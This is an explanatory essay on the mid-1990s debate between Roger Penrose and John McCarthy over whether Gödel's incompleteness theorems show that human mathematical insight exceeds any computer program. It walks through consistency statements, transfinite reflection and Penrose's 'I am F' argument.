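# Penrose's reply to McCarthy on whether AI programs can reflect on their own consistency

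## The 1995–96 exchange and the logic behind it

In the mid-1990s the Oxford mathematician and physicist Roger Penrose and the Stanford computer scientist John McCarthy disagreed in print about what Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem in logic means for artificial intelligence. Roughly, no consistent set of rules for arithmetic that a machine could check can prove every arithmetical truth, and none can prove its own consistency. Penrose held that human mathematicians can always recognize truths that a set of rules they trust cannot prove, and that a computer, which runs on such a set, cannot. McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, thought a program could reason about its own rules much as a person does.

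### Two books and their reviewers

The idea predates Penrose. The philosopher J. R. Lucas published a version in 1961, and Krajewski (2020), in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel's Theorem*, traces it further back to Alan Turing, who answered it in 1950, and to the logician Emil Post, who considered it in 1941 but decided it did not work.

Penrose took up the argument from Gödel's theorem in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). His journal summary of the book (Penrose, 1990) described its thesis as a claim about physics, that the laws of nature may leave room for processes no computer can properly simulate and that conscious thought may depend on them. Gödel's theorem was his reason for looking for such processes. McCarthy (1990) reviewed the book for the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society* and complained that it did not mention forty years of AI research. The review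 also included a short imaginary dialogue in which a program argues capably with Penrose about Gödel's theorem.

Penrose returned to the subject in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). The first half of the book greatly expands the argument from logic, and the second half is a search for the missing physics in the brain. In 1995 *Psyche*, a journal of consciousness research, published nine commentaries on the book. The logician Solomon Feferman's appeared in May, the philosopher David Chalmers's in June, McCarthy's in July and the computer scientist Drew McDermott's in October; the other five were by Bernard Baars, Stanley Klein, Tim Maudlin, Daryl McCullough and Hans Moravec. *Awareness and Understanding in Computer Programs* (McCarthy 1995) discusses only some problems with the first half of the book and does not repeat the points of the 1990 review, so McCarthy's case is spread over both pieces.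 Penrose (1996) answered all nine commentaries in January 1996, in "Beyond the Doubting of a Shadow".

Feferman (1995) did not fit neatly into either camp. In *Penrose's Gödelian Argument*, he agreed with Penrose that a computational model of the mind was extremely implausible, but thought the argument from Gödel did nothing to support that view. His commentary also gives the most careful account of the logic of the dispute.

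### Consistency, soundness and computations that never halt

A *formal system* is a fixed list of axioms and rules whose proofs a computer can check. Every system discussed here includes basic arithmetic. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers. ZFC, the set theory that can formalize most of mathematics, is far stronger. "T proves S" means that some finite string of symbols obeys T's rules and ends in the sentence S.

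A system T is *consistent* if no proof in it ends in a contradiction, such as 0 = 1. Proofs are strings of symbols, and Gödel found a way to number these strings, so the claim that T is consistent can be restated as a claim about whole numbers. The resulting sentence of arithmetic, the *consistency statement* Con(T), is true exactly when T is consistent. It belongs to T's own language, so it makes sense to ask whether T proves it.

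*Soundness* looks like a stronger property than consistency. A sound system proves only true sentences, whereas a consistent system can prove falsehoods as long as it doesn't contradict itself. But the two properties coincide for one kind of sentence, the kind that Penrose's argument needs.

A *P-sentence*, in Penrose's terminology, is a claim that a particular computation never halts. Logicians call it a Π1 sentence. For example, a program could check the whole numbers one at a time and halt if it finds one that is not the sum of four squares. The claim that this program never halts is a P-sentence, and it is true because Lagrange proved in 1770 that every whole number is the sum of four squares. Con(T) is also a P-sentence, because it amounts to the claim that a program listing the proofs of T in order, and halting at the first that ends in 0 = 1, never halts.

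If a computation halts, the record of its steps is a finite piece of arithmetic that T can verify line by line. T therefore proves every true claim that a given computation halts. A P-sentence says that a computation runs forever, so there is no finished record to verify, and T can prove the sentence only by a more general argument, if at all.

Now suppose that T is consistent. Can it prove a false P-sentence?

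1. Say that T proves "computation C never halts", and that this is false.
2. Then C halts after some finite number of steps, and since T proves every true halting claim, T proves "C halts".
3. T now proves both a sentence and its negation, so T is inconsistent, against the supposition.

If T is consistent, it cannot prove a false P-sentence. Conversely, an inconsistent system proves every sentence, including false P-sentences, so a system that proves no false P-sentence must be consistent. Feferman credits this observation to David Hilbert, who wanted consistency proofs because they would show that a system can be relied on for claims of this basic sort. Trusting T's consistency therefore commits a person to trusting every P-sentence that T proves, and vice versa.

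A consistent system can still prove a false halting claim. One example is Peano arithmetic with the added false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent". If Peano arithmetic is consistent, so is the enlarged system, because Peano arithmetic cannot refute the new axiom (by Gödel's second theorem, explained below). But the enlarged system proves the false halting claim that the search for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic will one day succeed. Feferman uses this system to correct a slip in *Shadows of the Mind*, where Penrose wrote that a consistent system stays consistent when one adds its own consistency statement. The enlarged system's consistency statement is true, but adding it makes the system inconsistent, because it implies that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which contradicts the false axiom. Penrose needed the further assumption that the system proves no false halting claims.

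Feferman had a related complaint, that *Shadows of the Mind* uses "sound" in two senses, sometimes for P-sentences alone and sometimes for all of arithmetic. The difference matters for any reasoner that makes claims about its own reliability. Alfred Tarski proved that a consistent system cannot define truth for all the sentences of its own language, so it cannot state its own soundness in the wide sense. It can, however, state its soundness for P-sentences, as Con(T). Penrose accepted the correction and agreed that the narrow sense is enough for all the Gödelian arguments in the book.

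### What a system can prove about itself

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is short: *if T is consistent, T does not prove Con(T)*.

A proof of Con(T) inside T would have had little value. As the textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* points out, an inconsistent system proves everything, including its own consistency, so such a proof would give a doubter no reason to stop doubting. The theorem mattered because it undermined Hilbert's hope of using weak systems to prove strong ones consistent. If ZFC cannot prove its own consistency, a system weaker than ZFC cannot prove it either.

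For Penrose and McCarthy, the reason the theorem holds matters more than the theorem itself. The argument starts from the *Gödel sentence* G(T), which Gödel constructed so that T proves it equivalent to the statement "no proof in T ends in G(T)". Suppose T proved G(T). Checking a proof is a finite calculation, so T would also prove that a proof of G(T) exists. But T would derive from G(T) that no such proof exists, so T would be inconsistent. If T is consistent, then, it does not prove G(T), and G(T) is true because it is true exactly when no such proof exists. Penrose relies on this half of Gödel's first theorem.

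Nothing in the last paragraph went beyond elementary reasoning about finite strings. Peano arithmetic and anything stronger can reproduce it, and there the argument runs as follows. If T has a proof of G(T), then T has a proof that it has one. T also has a proof that it has none, because it can pass from G(T) to the statement equivalent to it. Put the two together and T has a proof of a contradiction. Turn that around:

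Con(T) → "T does not prove G(T)" → G(T)

T proves this whole chain. The laborious part is proving the first claim, that if T proves a statement, T also proves that it proves that statement. According to the textbook, the tedious details for Peano arithmetic take about a dozen pages. The second theorem then follows quickly. If T also proved Con(T), it could use the chain to prove G(T), which a consistent T cannot do.

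So T itself proves "if T is consistent, then G(T) is true". The "if" part is what it cannot prove. (The converse, from G(T) to Con(T), is trivial: if there is anything at all that T fails to prove, T is consistent. The two sentences are therefore provably equivalent, and Penrose uses "G(F)" for the consistency statement of a system F. Feferman grumbles that on this reading the conditional from one to the other says nothing. It has content when G(T) is Gödel's original sentence.)

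Gödel's reasoning shows that if T is consistent, then G(T) is true, and a machine working in T can prove this conditional too. The popular argument against AI, that we can see the truth of a Gödel sentence the machine cannot prove, therefore also requires us to know that T is consistent. A person does not get that knowledge from a proof in T any more than the machine does. Hardly anyone doubts that Peano arithmetic is consistent, because its axioms look so plainly true of the whole numbers, but nobody would be entitled to the same confidence about a system with thousands of unfamiliar axioms. If people have an advantage over machines here, it has to lie in how they come to be entitled to assume consistency. McCarthy addresses this point by arguing that a program can reason about its own consistency.

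### Penrose's basic claim

Penrose thinks people do have that advantage. His central conclusion in the early part of *Shadows of the Mind* is that human mathematicians are "not using a knowably sound algorithm" to find out what is true in mathematics. He labels this conclusion G, which is different from the sentence G(T).

The book argues for it with computations instead of formal systems. It numbers all the computations that take a single whole number as input and writes C_q(n) for the q-th of them run on the number n. Let A be a procedure for establishing P-sentences. Given the pair (q, n), A halts only when it has derived, by any of its methods, that C_q(n) never halts. A is sound if, whenever it halts on (q, n), C_q(n) in fact never halts.

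If A is given only pairs of the form (n, n), it is a computation on a single number, so it is somewhere on the list, say in place k. Running A on (n, n) is then the same as running C_k on n, and when n = k, running A on (k, k) is the same as running C_k on k. If this computation halted, A would have certified that C_k(k) never halts when in fact it does, and a sound procedure does not do that. So C_k(k) never halts, but A never certifies this, because A would have to halt to do so.

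Anyone who knows that A is sound can follow those steps and conclude that C_k(k) runs forever. Suppose A contained every method mathematicians have for establishing P-sentences, and they knew A to be sound. They could then establish a P-sentence that A cannot, so A would not contain all their methods. This is claim G. Feferman observes that the theorem behind it is the first half of Gödel's first theorem in another form, since one can recast any theorem-generating machine as a formal system and vice versa.

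The argument is valid, but it depends on the word "knowably", which Penrose thinks sets no unusual requirement. Mathematicians accept a set of rules because they understand what the rules are about and can see that the axioms are true and that the inferences preserve truth. Anyone who accepts rules for this reason already believes that they never lead to a falsehood, and therefore that they are consistent, a belief that goes beyond anything the rules prove. In the 1996 reply, Penrose traces this conviction to a logic course he took at Cambridge in 1952–53, when he was a graduate student in geometry with views close to what people later called strong AI. He concluded from the course that Gödel had shown how to get beyond any system of rules, "so long as those rules could themselves be trusted". *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* quotes a similar remark from a 1951 lecture by Gödel,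 that someone who perceives certain axioms to be correct and also believes that they contain all of mathematics contradicts himself.

Feferman doubts that trust in a system has to come from understanding what the system is about. Logicians have proved some systems consistent by reducing them to others that there is better reason to accept, and such a proof establishes G(T) without appealing to truth in the wide sense. This is a fair point about how people come to know Gödel sentences, but it does not affect claim G, which requires only that they know the system is sound for P-sentences, however they found out.

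A more serious limit is that claim G rules out little. Mathematicians might be following an algorithm that is unsound or too complicated for anyone to know. They might even have a full description of the algorithm and be unable to tell that it is sound, or that it is theirs. Penrose lists similar possibilities, grants that they are logically open, and asks whether they are plausible. Gödel was more careful, concluding in his 1951 lecture only that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or some problems about whole-number equations are absolutely unsolvable. By Krajewski's account, most mathematical logicians still hold that Gödel's theorems alone do not settle which.

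Penrose remarks with some satisfaction that none of the nine commentators disputed claim G. McDermott and Baars pointed out that mathematicians make errors, and Chalmers, Maudlin and Moravec argued that probably nobody could know the algorithm in question. Both objections are compatible with claim G, so these commentators had little need to dispute it. *Shadows of the Mind* contains a further argument that is meant to rule out both objections, starting from the supposition "I am F" for a given system F. Penrose complained that everyone but Chalmers had missed this argument.

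## McCarthy's case that a program can reason about its own consistency

McCarthy's 1995 commentary starts with awareness and understanding, which Penrose thought AI researchers had no idea how to give a computer program. McCarthy largely accepts Penrose's description of both and sketches a robot that would have them.

### A robot that can inspect its beliefs

The robot stores everything it knows or believes as sentences in a language of mathematical logic. This would be inefficient in practice, but it keeps the discussion short. McCarthy calls one part of the robot's memory its *consciousness*. The robot can reason only with sentences in consciousness. Its conclusions also enter consciousness, displacing some older sentences into the main memory. If somebody walks into the room, a sentence recording this appears in consciousness automatically. The robot acts when it infers that it should,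 and its actions include mental ones, such as fetching a sentence from the main memory.

Self-awareness works the same way, except that the sentences are about the robot itself. The robot can observe the state of its power supply, keep a journal of its past beliefs, form sentences about its goals, and observe how it arrived at its current beliefs. It should be able to answer "Why don't I believe P?"

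An ordinary program may keep a list of subgoals and work through them, but McCarthy (1997), in *Todd Moody's Zombies*, points out that this doesn't count as observing its goals unless the program can also examine the list. Some reasoning programs of the time recorded which beliefs depended on which others, but not as sentences they could reason with. McCarthy (2004), in *Notes on Self-Awareness*, expected that programs could eventually have far more self-awareness than people, because a programmer can make every part of a machine's memory readable to the program. In the mid-1990s, a program that could reason about its own mental state was still a design. McCarthy (1995), in *Making Robots Conscious of their Mental States*, says that some programs had some of the components, but none had all of them.

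### The telephone number

Suppose somebody asks the robot to phone Ann. If it knows her number or can work it out, ordinary deduction will produce it. The case where it doesn't know is harder. Checking whether the number is in memory isn't enough, because the number might follow from other beliefs, such as that Ann shares a line with Carl and that Carl's number is 555-0107. A failed search for a proof isn't enough either, since the search may have been too short to find it. The robot has to conclude that no proof exists before it can stop thinking and ask someone.

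McCarthy argues that inconsistent beliefs would imply every possible answer to the question of Ann's number, so a proof that the robot doesn't know the number would also prove that its beliefs are consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, a consistent set of beliefs that includes arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. McCarthy had been thinking about this for years. A working note in his files, *axiomatizing knowledge using consistency* (1981), already connects proving non-knowledge with proving consistency.

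His way round is to settle for a conditional. A *relative consistency* result has the form "if T is consistent, so is T with this sentence added". Gödel proved a famous one in published work of 1940: if the usual axioms of set theory are consistent, they remain so when one adds the axiom of choice and the continuum hypothesis. The robot needs something much humbler. If its beliefs are consistent, and remain so when it adds "Ann's number is not 555-0199", then they don't imply that her number is 555-0199. McCarthy says that the cases of main interest to AI avoid the complications Gödel faced, and a toy example shows why. Say the robot believes that

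1. everyone has exactly one telephone number,
2. Bob's number is 555-0142, and
3. Ann's number is different from Bob's.

None of the robot's other beliefs, which include arithmetic, are about telephone numbers. If all its beliefs are consistent, they have a *model*, an imaginary situation in which every one of them is true. Ann has some number in that situation. If we change it to 555-0123 and leave everything else alone, the beliefs are all still true, because everyone still has exactly one number, Bob still has his, and Ann's still differs from it. Anything that follows from the beliefs has to be true in all their models, and in this one Ann's number is not 555-0199, so the beliefs don't imply that it is. The same argument works for any other number, with a different replacement where necessary. So if the robot's beliefs are consistent, it doesn't know Ann's number.

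The robot can also do this without imagining situations. Given a supposed proof that Ann's number is 555-0199, it can reinterpret "number" throughout to mean 555-0123 for Ann and the ordinary number for everyone else. The three beliefs remain provable under the new reading, but the last line becomes "555-0123 is 555-0199", so the supposed proof is now a proof of a contradiction. This reinterpretation is a mechanical operation on strings of symbols, so it can be expressed in arithmetic, and the robot can prove within its own theory that "if my beliefs are consistent, I cannot prove that Ann's number is 555-0199".

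The computer scientist Donald Perlis turned this kind of reinterpretation into a rule. In *Autocircumscription*, he allows a reasoner to conclude that it does not know a sentence if all the axioms hold under a new reading and the sentence fails under that reading. The reasoner no longer has to add "if I am consistent". No fixed theory can reach such conclusions about itself, so the rule is added to a theory T, and its conclusions are about what T proves without the rule. Perlis proved that if T is consistent and its axioms don't already mention knowledge, the enlarged theory is also consistent and is never wrong when it concludes that T fails to prove something.

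A robot could also reason about its beliefs in a stronger theory. ZFC, for example, proves that Peano arithmetic is consistent by constructing the set of whole numbers and checking that the axioms are true of it. If the robot's everyday beliefs consist of Peano arithmetic and a few facts about telephones, it can use ZFC to conclude outright that it doesn't know Ann's number. It is then relying on ZFC, whose consistency it can't prove in ZFC. McCarthy doesn't suggest that moving to stronger theories ever leads to one that proves its own consistency. But people are no better off, since someone who says she doesn't know Ann's number hasn't checked her beliefs for consistency and would probably admit, if pressed, that they contain a contradiction.

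This is a good case that a program can have useful knowledge of its own ignorance. It doesn't yet answer Penrose's argument, since T could already prove "if T is consistent, then G(T) is true". Penrose is interested in the mathematician who trusts T and therefore asserts G(T) without the condition.

### Who supplies the confidence

McCarthy had discussed that mathematician earlier, in the imaginary dialogue in his review of *The Emperor's New Mind*. In a draft of the review, McCarthy (1989) introduces the dialogue by remarking that one line of LISP, the programming language he invented, is enough to form a Gödel sentence from a description of a system's proofs, so finding the sentence is routine.

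In McCarthy's dialogue, the character Penrose asks the program which logical system it uses, and promises to produce a true sentence that it can't prove. The program makes him the same offer. He replies that he doesn't use a fixed system. The program says that it can use any system he likes, and that his proposal is like a contest to name the largest number, with the program going first. It will also accept any extension of arithmetic by what it calls self-confidence principles, such as consistency statements, added repeatedly through the transfinite. Penrose objects that no program can list all the stages of such a process. "So what?" says the program. If he proposes an extension, it will trust the new theory as far as it trusts his description of the stage. If he has confidence in the theory and the program doesn't, it will still use the theory, and he can apply his confidence to the results.

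McCarthy thought many people wrongly assume a machine has to do all its mathematics inside one axiomatic system. A program that only derives theorems from Peano arithmetic will never derive the Gödel sentence of Peano arithmetic, but a program can also treat Peano arithmetic as one theory among many and move to a stronger one.

Changing systems doesn't fully exempt the program from Gödel's theorem. If it runs without outside help, its rules for changing systems are part of its program, and one could in principle list everything it will ever assert. Feferman observed that any theorem-generating machine can be recast as a formal system, and this applies to the whole list. The program in the dialogue avoids this problem because it takes suggestions from the Penrose character. But then he is the one providing the confidence in those systems, and a defender of the real Penrose could fairly say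 that this was his point all along, that the machine does the deductions while the human knows which systems deserve trust.

Humans can lack confidence too. In a note McCarthy left out of the draft, the program says that when it deals with "wise guys like you" it uses New Foundations, a set theory by W. V. Quine whose consistency was then an open question. Penrose objects that some people think the theory is inconsistent. The program agrees and says this makes Penrose less confident in the Gödel sentence he constructs for it.

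### Adding consistency statements without end

The 1995 commentary contains a second dialogue, between A, who argues for human superiority, and B, who answers for the robot. A begins with the usual claim that Gödel's theorem yields a sentence the robot can't prove. B answers that the robot can apply the same construction to its own system to get a stronger one, or to the system of whoever it is talking to. A replies that even if the robot repeats this through the transfinite, there is a limit to the stages it can use, which a human could in principle find by reading its program.

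The process starts at stage 0 with a system such as Peano arithmetic. Stage 1 adds the statement that stage 0 is consistent, stage 2 adds the statement that stage 1 is consistent, and so on. Each new stage proves something the previous one could not. Stage ω, the first after all the finite stages, combines their axioms. It doesn't prove its own consistency either, so stage ω+1 adds that statement, and the sequence continues through the *ordinals*, the numbers that mark positions in such sequences.

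Stating at stage ω+1 that stage ω is consistent requires a finite description of stage ω, which has infinitely many axioms. The description is a program that lists the earlier stages to be collected. A code for such a program is an *ordinal notation*, and many different programs can describe the same ordinal. B raises this difficulty. Somebody has to establish that a notation really describes an ordinal, and the resulting system depends on the notation as well as on the ordinal.

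A theorem that Turing proved in 1939 shows how much the process depends on the notation. Every true P-sentence is provable at some stage, and stage ω+1 is enough, which Feferman remarks is surprisingly low. The proof shows why a machine can't get round Gödel's theorem simply by adding consistency statements, although the result seems to offer a way to do so.

Take Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, which nobody had settled when McCarthy and Penrose were writing. Like the four-squares theorem, it is a P-sentence. Now describe stage ω with a program that lists stage 0, stage 1, stage 2 and so on, but checks one more even number before each entry. If it ever finds a counterexample, it lists stage ω+1 instead, meaning the system this very program describes together with that system's consistency statement. (The definition looks circular, but a standard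 theorem about computation allows a program to refer to its own code.)

1. If there is a counterexample, stage ω includes stage ω+1, and therefore includes its own consistency statement. By Gödel's second theorem, stage ω is then inconsistent.
2. That reasoning is elementary enough for Peano arithmetic to carry out, so stage ω+1 can prove its conclusion: if there is a counterexample, stage ω is inconsistent.
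3. Stage ω+1 has the axiom that stage ω is consistent. It therefore proves that there is no counterexample, which is Goldbach's conjecture.

Anyone could have written this system down in 1995 without learning anything about prime numbers. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, the program lists only the finite stages, the notation is valid, and the system is sound. If the conjecture is false, the system is inconsistent and "proves" it anyway. One can tell whether the system is sound only by finding out whether the conjecture is true.

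Turing had hoped to go further and prove all true sentences of the form "this program halts on every input". According to Feferman, whose paper on the subject appeared in 1962, adding consistency statements is not enough to do this. Neither is adding, for each sentence S, the axiom "if T proves S, then S", which is a simple *reflection principle*. A stronger reflection principle is enough. It allows one to conclude that all numbers have a property if T proves that each particular number has it. Feferman proved that adding this principle repeatedly through the ordinals yields every truth of arithmetic, but again only for someone who can choose the right notations.

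No program can list the valid notations. If one could, a second program could use that list to write down every P-sentence provable at any of the listed stages. Given that Peano arithmetic is sound, a valid notation never leads to a false axiom, so every P-sentence written down would be true. Turing's theorem implies that every true P-sentence would be included. But the argument about C_k(k) shows that a sound procedure always misses at least one true P-sentence.

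Penrose deals with this in a single paragraph, which he calls a side comment, in the part of his reply about free will. He notes that *Shadows of the Mind* had already described the procedure, and wonders why McCarthy and McCullough repeated it without mentioning his discussion. He had concluded there that repeated Gödelization gives no mechanical procedure for establishing the truth of P-sentences. Feferman had confirmed this, while pointing out that the book credited him with a theorem that was Turing's.

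Penrose is right about the mathematics, but McCarthy's B never claimed to have such a procedure and brought up the notations as an obstacle. The obstacle would separate people from machines only if people could recognize valid notations that no program could, and the Goldbach example doesn't support that. A mathematician in 1995 would have been as unable as any program to tell whether that notation was valid. When logicians accept a notation, they prove that it describes an ordinal, and B's question about which axioms such proofs may use applies to them too.

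In the preceding paragraph of his reply, Penrose argues that a physical theory able to accommodate human understanding would have to go beyond even *oracle machines*, imaginary computers that receive correct answers to questions about whether programs halt, and beyond a transfinite hierarchy of more powerful machines. The ability to recognize every valid notation would exceed that hierarchy. But nobody has shown that people have such an ability, and Turing's theorem gives no reason to think they do.

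The robot has a limit if it accepts only valid notations, but A's claim that a human could find that limit depends on knowing that the robot makes no mistakes. This is the "knowably sound" condition in claim G. Someone who knew that the robot accepts only valid notations could combine them into one for a still larger ordinal. Combining them is mechanical, so the robot could do it too if it had the same assurance. McCarthy also found it implausible that human thought, outside the theory of computable functions itself, could depend much on such advanced considerations, and he suspected that Penrose might agree.

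### Theories as objects, and conclusions that can be withdrawn

McCarthy explains Penrose's conviction by saying that Penrose uses two kinds of reasoning that he implicitly denies to machines. One is reasoning about theories in general. Penrose talks about "any system F", but as far as McCarthy could see, he never lets the program do so. There is no obvious reason why it shouldn't. In the draft of the earlier review, McCarthy explains how to set this up by defining in set theory what an axiomatic theory is, what an interpretation is, and what it means for a sentence to hold in an interpretation. Gödel's theorem is then an ordinary theorem about these objects, and so is the fact that a theory's Gödel sentence holds in the theory's models, if it has any. By then Natarajan Shankar had proved a version of Gödel's theorem with an interactive theorem prover.

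This part of the diagnosis is a little unfair to *Shadows of the Mind*. In reply to other critics, Penrose points out that the robots in one of the book's later arguments may think about noncomputable systems and uncountable infinities as freely as human mathematicians do. He restricts only the sentences they may formally assert.

The other kind is *nonmonotonic reasoning*, in which a new premise can force the reasoner to withdraw a conclusion. Everyday reasoning often works this way, but ordinary mathematical proof never does, since adding an axiom can't remove a theorem. In one of McCarthy's examples, a car won't start, and one conjectures that nothing is wrong with it beyond what would explain the symptoms so far. Another symptom may change the diagnosis. McCarthy had formalized this style of inference as *circumscription*, and Perlis borrowed from it for his rule for recognizing ignorance.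 McCarthy held that mathematicians also reason this way when they decide what to accept as an axiom. They adopted the axiom of choice, for example, without first proving it from something more basic.

McCarthy doesn't explain how this applies to consistency, but the application is natural. A program could assume that its theory is consistent, use that assumption to assert G(T), and retract both if it found a contradiction. The assumption would supply what the robot lacked in the telephone example, where it had only the conditional.

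It would also change how Gödel's theorem applies to the program. Suppose a program believes of every computation that it will never halt, and gives up that belief if the computation does halt. For each P-sentence, this crude program eventually settles on the right answer and keeps it, which no formal system does. This is consistent with Gödel's theorem because no program can list the beliefs that will be permanent. The drawback is that the program can't tell which of its current beliefs are permanent.

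Penrose would not count such beliefs as mathematical knowledge. His claim G is about establishing P-sentences, and a default assumption doesn't establish anything. So the disagreement is about why mathematicians trust a system such as ZFC. If they see that its axioms are true, McCarthy's program has only a substitute for that knowledge. If they accept the axioms because these work well and nobody has found a contradiction, a program can do the same. The second kind of trust has gone wrong in at least one well-known case. Gottlob Frege spent years building a logical system for arithmetic that he took to be consistent, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him pointing out a contradiction in it.

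## Penrose's reply and how it holds up

Penrose names McCarthy in five paragraphs of the 1996 reply but does not discuss in any of them whether a program can reason about its own consistency. The paragraph on repeated Gödelization comes closest. The other four are about Penrose's reading, simulated environments, free will and the nature of consciousness.

### What Penrose says to McCarthy

Penrose more or less concedes that he missed the AI literature. He says he has never been good at searching the literature, even in his own subject, and prefers to pick up a few key points, work alone and compare notes much later. He tells McCarthy and two other commentators to "take note" that the robots in *Shadows of the Mind* could already learn in simulated environments. McCarthy had also called Penrose's ideas about free will "quite confused" and "not repairable". Penrose answers that he isn't sure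 what his views are, and that they are hardly definite enough to be beyond repair.

A decade later, in *The Lucas-Penrose Thesis*, a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, McCarthy (2006) complained that Penrose doesn't cite the criticisms he answers, so no critic can accuse him of misunderstanding. This isn't true of the 1996 reply, which opens with a list of all nine commentaries and usually makes clear whose point Penrose is answering. McCarthy also remembered the reply as containing a dialogue in which Penrose gets the better of a computer program. That dialogue is in *Shadows of the Mind*, published the year before McCarthy's commentary, and the person who talks with the robot is a character named Albert Imperator.

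McCarthy had better grounds for complaining that Penrose didn't answer his main points. Penrose doesn't discuss relative consistency or nonmonotonic reasoning. He touches on reasoning about theories only when he tells other critics that the book's robots may think about whatever they like.

Penrose's one substantial answer to McCarthy comes near the end, where he places McCarthy in the "no big deal" school of consciousness. McCarthy had defined awareness, belief, understanding and free will by what a program can do. Penrose replies that such definitions are easy to write, but he isn't convinced that they capture the qualities people have. He doesn't accept that McCarthy's systems would be conscious "in the sense that one could actually be such a system".

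Penrose's rejection of McCarthy's definitions depends on his logical argument rather than on intuition. Shortly after rejecting them, he adds that scientists should concentrate on what they can observe from outside, and that they would suspect a system of being conscious if it reproduced all the outward effects of consciousness. He claims that no program could reproduce them. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), which classifies objections to digital consciousness, accordingly puts the Gödelian argument among those about what outputs a computer can produce. Penrose himself says that McCarthy "does not appreciate the force" of the argument.

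In 1996, Penrose suggested that the non-computable step might be the selection of one of several superposed quantum states in the brain. In a 2024 talk, he still held that computable physics can't account for consciousness, and still saw a possible link between consciousness and the collapse of the wave function. The Foundational Questions Institute posted the talk in November 2026 as *Are Quantum & Consciousness Connected?*

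### The argument from "I am F"

Penrose most wanted his critics to answer the new logical argument in *Shadows of the Mind*. *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019) calls it the most sophisticated and promising argument of its kind. Lucas's older version works only if people can recognize the consistency of every consistent system a machine might use. Stern (2018), in *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox*, finds that implausible and notes similar remarks by Paul Benacerraf and Per Lindström. The new argument doesn't require anyone to inspect a system and find it consistent.

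Let "I am F" be short for "the system F contains every method of mathematical proof that humans could in principle use". Let F′ be F with "I am F" added as an axiom. A mathematician who comes across F can then reason as follows.

1. Suppose I am F. My methods of proof are sound, so F is sound.
2. F′ adds only the sentence "I am F", which is true on this supposition. So F′ is sound too.
3. G(F′) is therefore true, and F′ cannot prove it.
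4. I have now established the conditional "if I am F, then G(F′) is true". If F contains all my methods, F can prove this conditional.
5. F′ has "I am F" as an axiom, so F′ can prove G(F′).
6. This contradicts step 3, so I am not F.

The mathematician can be confident in F just by supposing "I am F", without knowing that this is true. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, And Mathematics*, summarized the argument as starting from "I know that I am F", which would show only that people can't find out which system they are. Penrose insists on the weaker starting point because it gives the stronger conclusion that people are not any such system they could come to know.

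Penrose then applies the argument to robots. The finished program of a robot mathematician might be hopelessly complicated, but its builders would know the procedures that produced it, including the learning methods, the simulated environment and the random inputs. One could in principle use those procedures to compute every P-sentence that such robots would ever mark as unassailable, and so construct a formal system. A robot that vouches for its own methods and understands Gödel's theorem can run the argument with "I came from these procedures" in place of "I am F". In the book's dialogue, the robot MJC does this, decides that God must have put a divine algorithm into it through the random elements in its construction, and goes mad. Penrose says he never believed a computer could converse as fluently as MJC. Computers now can, but his argument didn't depend on their being unable to, since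 he assumed the robot had its abilities in order to refute that assumption.

### Can a reasoner trust itself?

Chalmers thought the new argument avoided the obvious flaws in the earlier ones, but decided that Penrose had blamed the wrong assumption for the contradiction. Chalmers blamed step 1, where the mathematician is certain of being sound. At McCullough's suggestion, he adapted a result of the logician Martin Löb to show this.

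For a reasoner that knows basic arithmetic, can tell what it believes, and knows that it draws simple logical consequences, Gödel's method gives a sentence G equivalent to "I do not believe G".

1. If the reasoner believed G, it would believe that it doesn't believe G. It can tell what it believes, so it would also believe that it does. Its beliefs would be inconsistent.
2. The reasoner can work this out. If it is certain that its beliefs are consistent, it concludes that it doesn't believe G.
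3. But this conclusion is equivalent to G, so the reasoner now believes G, and its beliefs are inconsistent.

This argument applies even if the reasoner isn't a computer. If certainty about oneself is enough to cause a contradiction, Penrose can't use a similar contradiction to show that people aren't computers.

*Can Humans Escape Gödel?* (McCullough 1995) makes the point with a thought experiment. Probes in a subject's brain flash a "no" light whenever the subject believes that the answer to a question is no. The experimenter asks, "Will the 'no' light flash?" If the subject's beliefs are all true, the right answer is no, but the subject can't believe this without making the light flash, however hard they think. McCullough concludes that either people can't be certain of their own soundness or mathematics can never describe the brain. The second option would be awkward for Penrose, who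 hopes for a physical theory of the mind.

Penrose calls the idea that no reasoner can consistently trust itself "far too drastic". He thinks the paradoxes arise because Chalmers and McCullough let the reasoner make any kind of assertion, much as Russell's paradox arises from allowing any kind of set. He describes a non-computable system B that asserts a P-sentence exactly when it is true. B may reflect privately that it is always right, but it may announce only verdicts on P-sentences. The troublesome sentence, "B does not assert this sentence", isn't a P-sentence, so B never has to judge it and can trust itself without contradiction.

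This answer is better than it may look. For a computer program, "this program never asserts this sentence" *is* a P-sentence, because it amounts to the claim that a search through the program's output never succeeds. The statement that a program is sound for P-sentences is also a P-sentence, namely the program's consistency statement. So the restriction to P-sentences protects B but not a program that knows its own code, and computability matters more than Chalmers allowed.

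But B is a poor model for the mathematician in the new argument. B would assert exactly the same P-sentences if it had no confidence in itself. The mathematician uses self-confidence to reach a new conclusion, G(F′), and the contradiction comes from that step. B is also right about every P-sentence by definition, which isn't true of any mathematician.

McCarthy's robot avoids the contradiction in another way, by asserting only what follows if its beliefs are consistent. At step 4 it therefore gets "if I am F and F′ is consistent, then G(F′) is true". Adding "I am F" leaves "if F′ is consistent, then G(F′) is true", which F′ can prove without contradiction. Penrose would say that a mathematician doesn't attach this condition, because accepting a system's proofs already means trusting the system. According to *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025), a core objection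 to Penrose and Lucas is that people can't be certain of their own soundness either.

### Which steps fail

Logicians have since tried to write the new argument out in full. Shapiro (2003), in *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose's new argument*, found that the argument seems to need notions of truth and knowability that apply to all sentences, including sentences about truth and knowability. With such notions, its premises are inconsistent. The usual ways of restricting them either make the argument invalid or require assumptions that a defender of mechanism needn't grant.

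Stern goes through the argument line by line and finds that it relies on two principles: whatever humans can prove is true, and whatever one has just proved is something humans can prove. John Myhill and Richard Montague showed in the early 1960s that these principles are inconsistent together, though each sounds harmless alone. A contradiction derived from both is therefore not evidence about machines.

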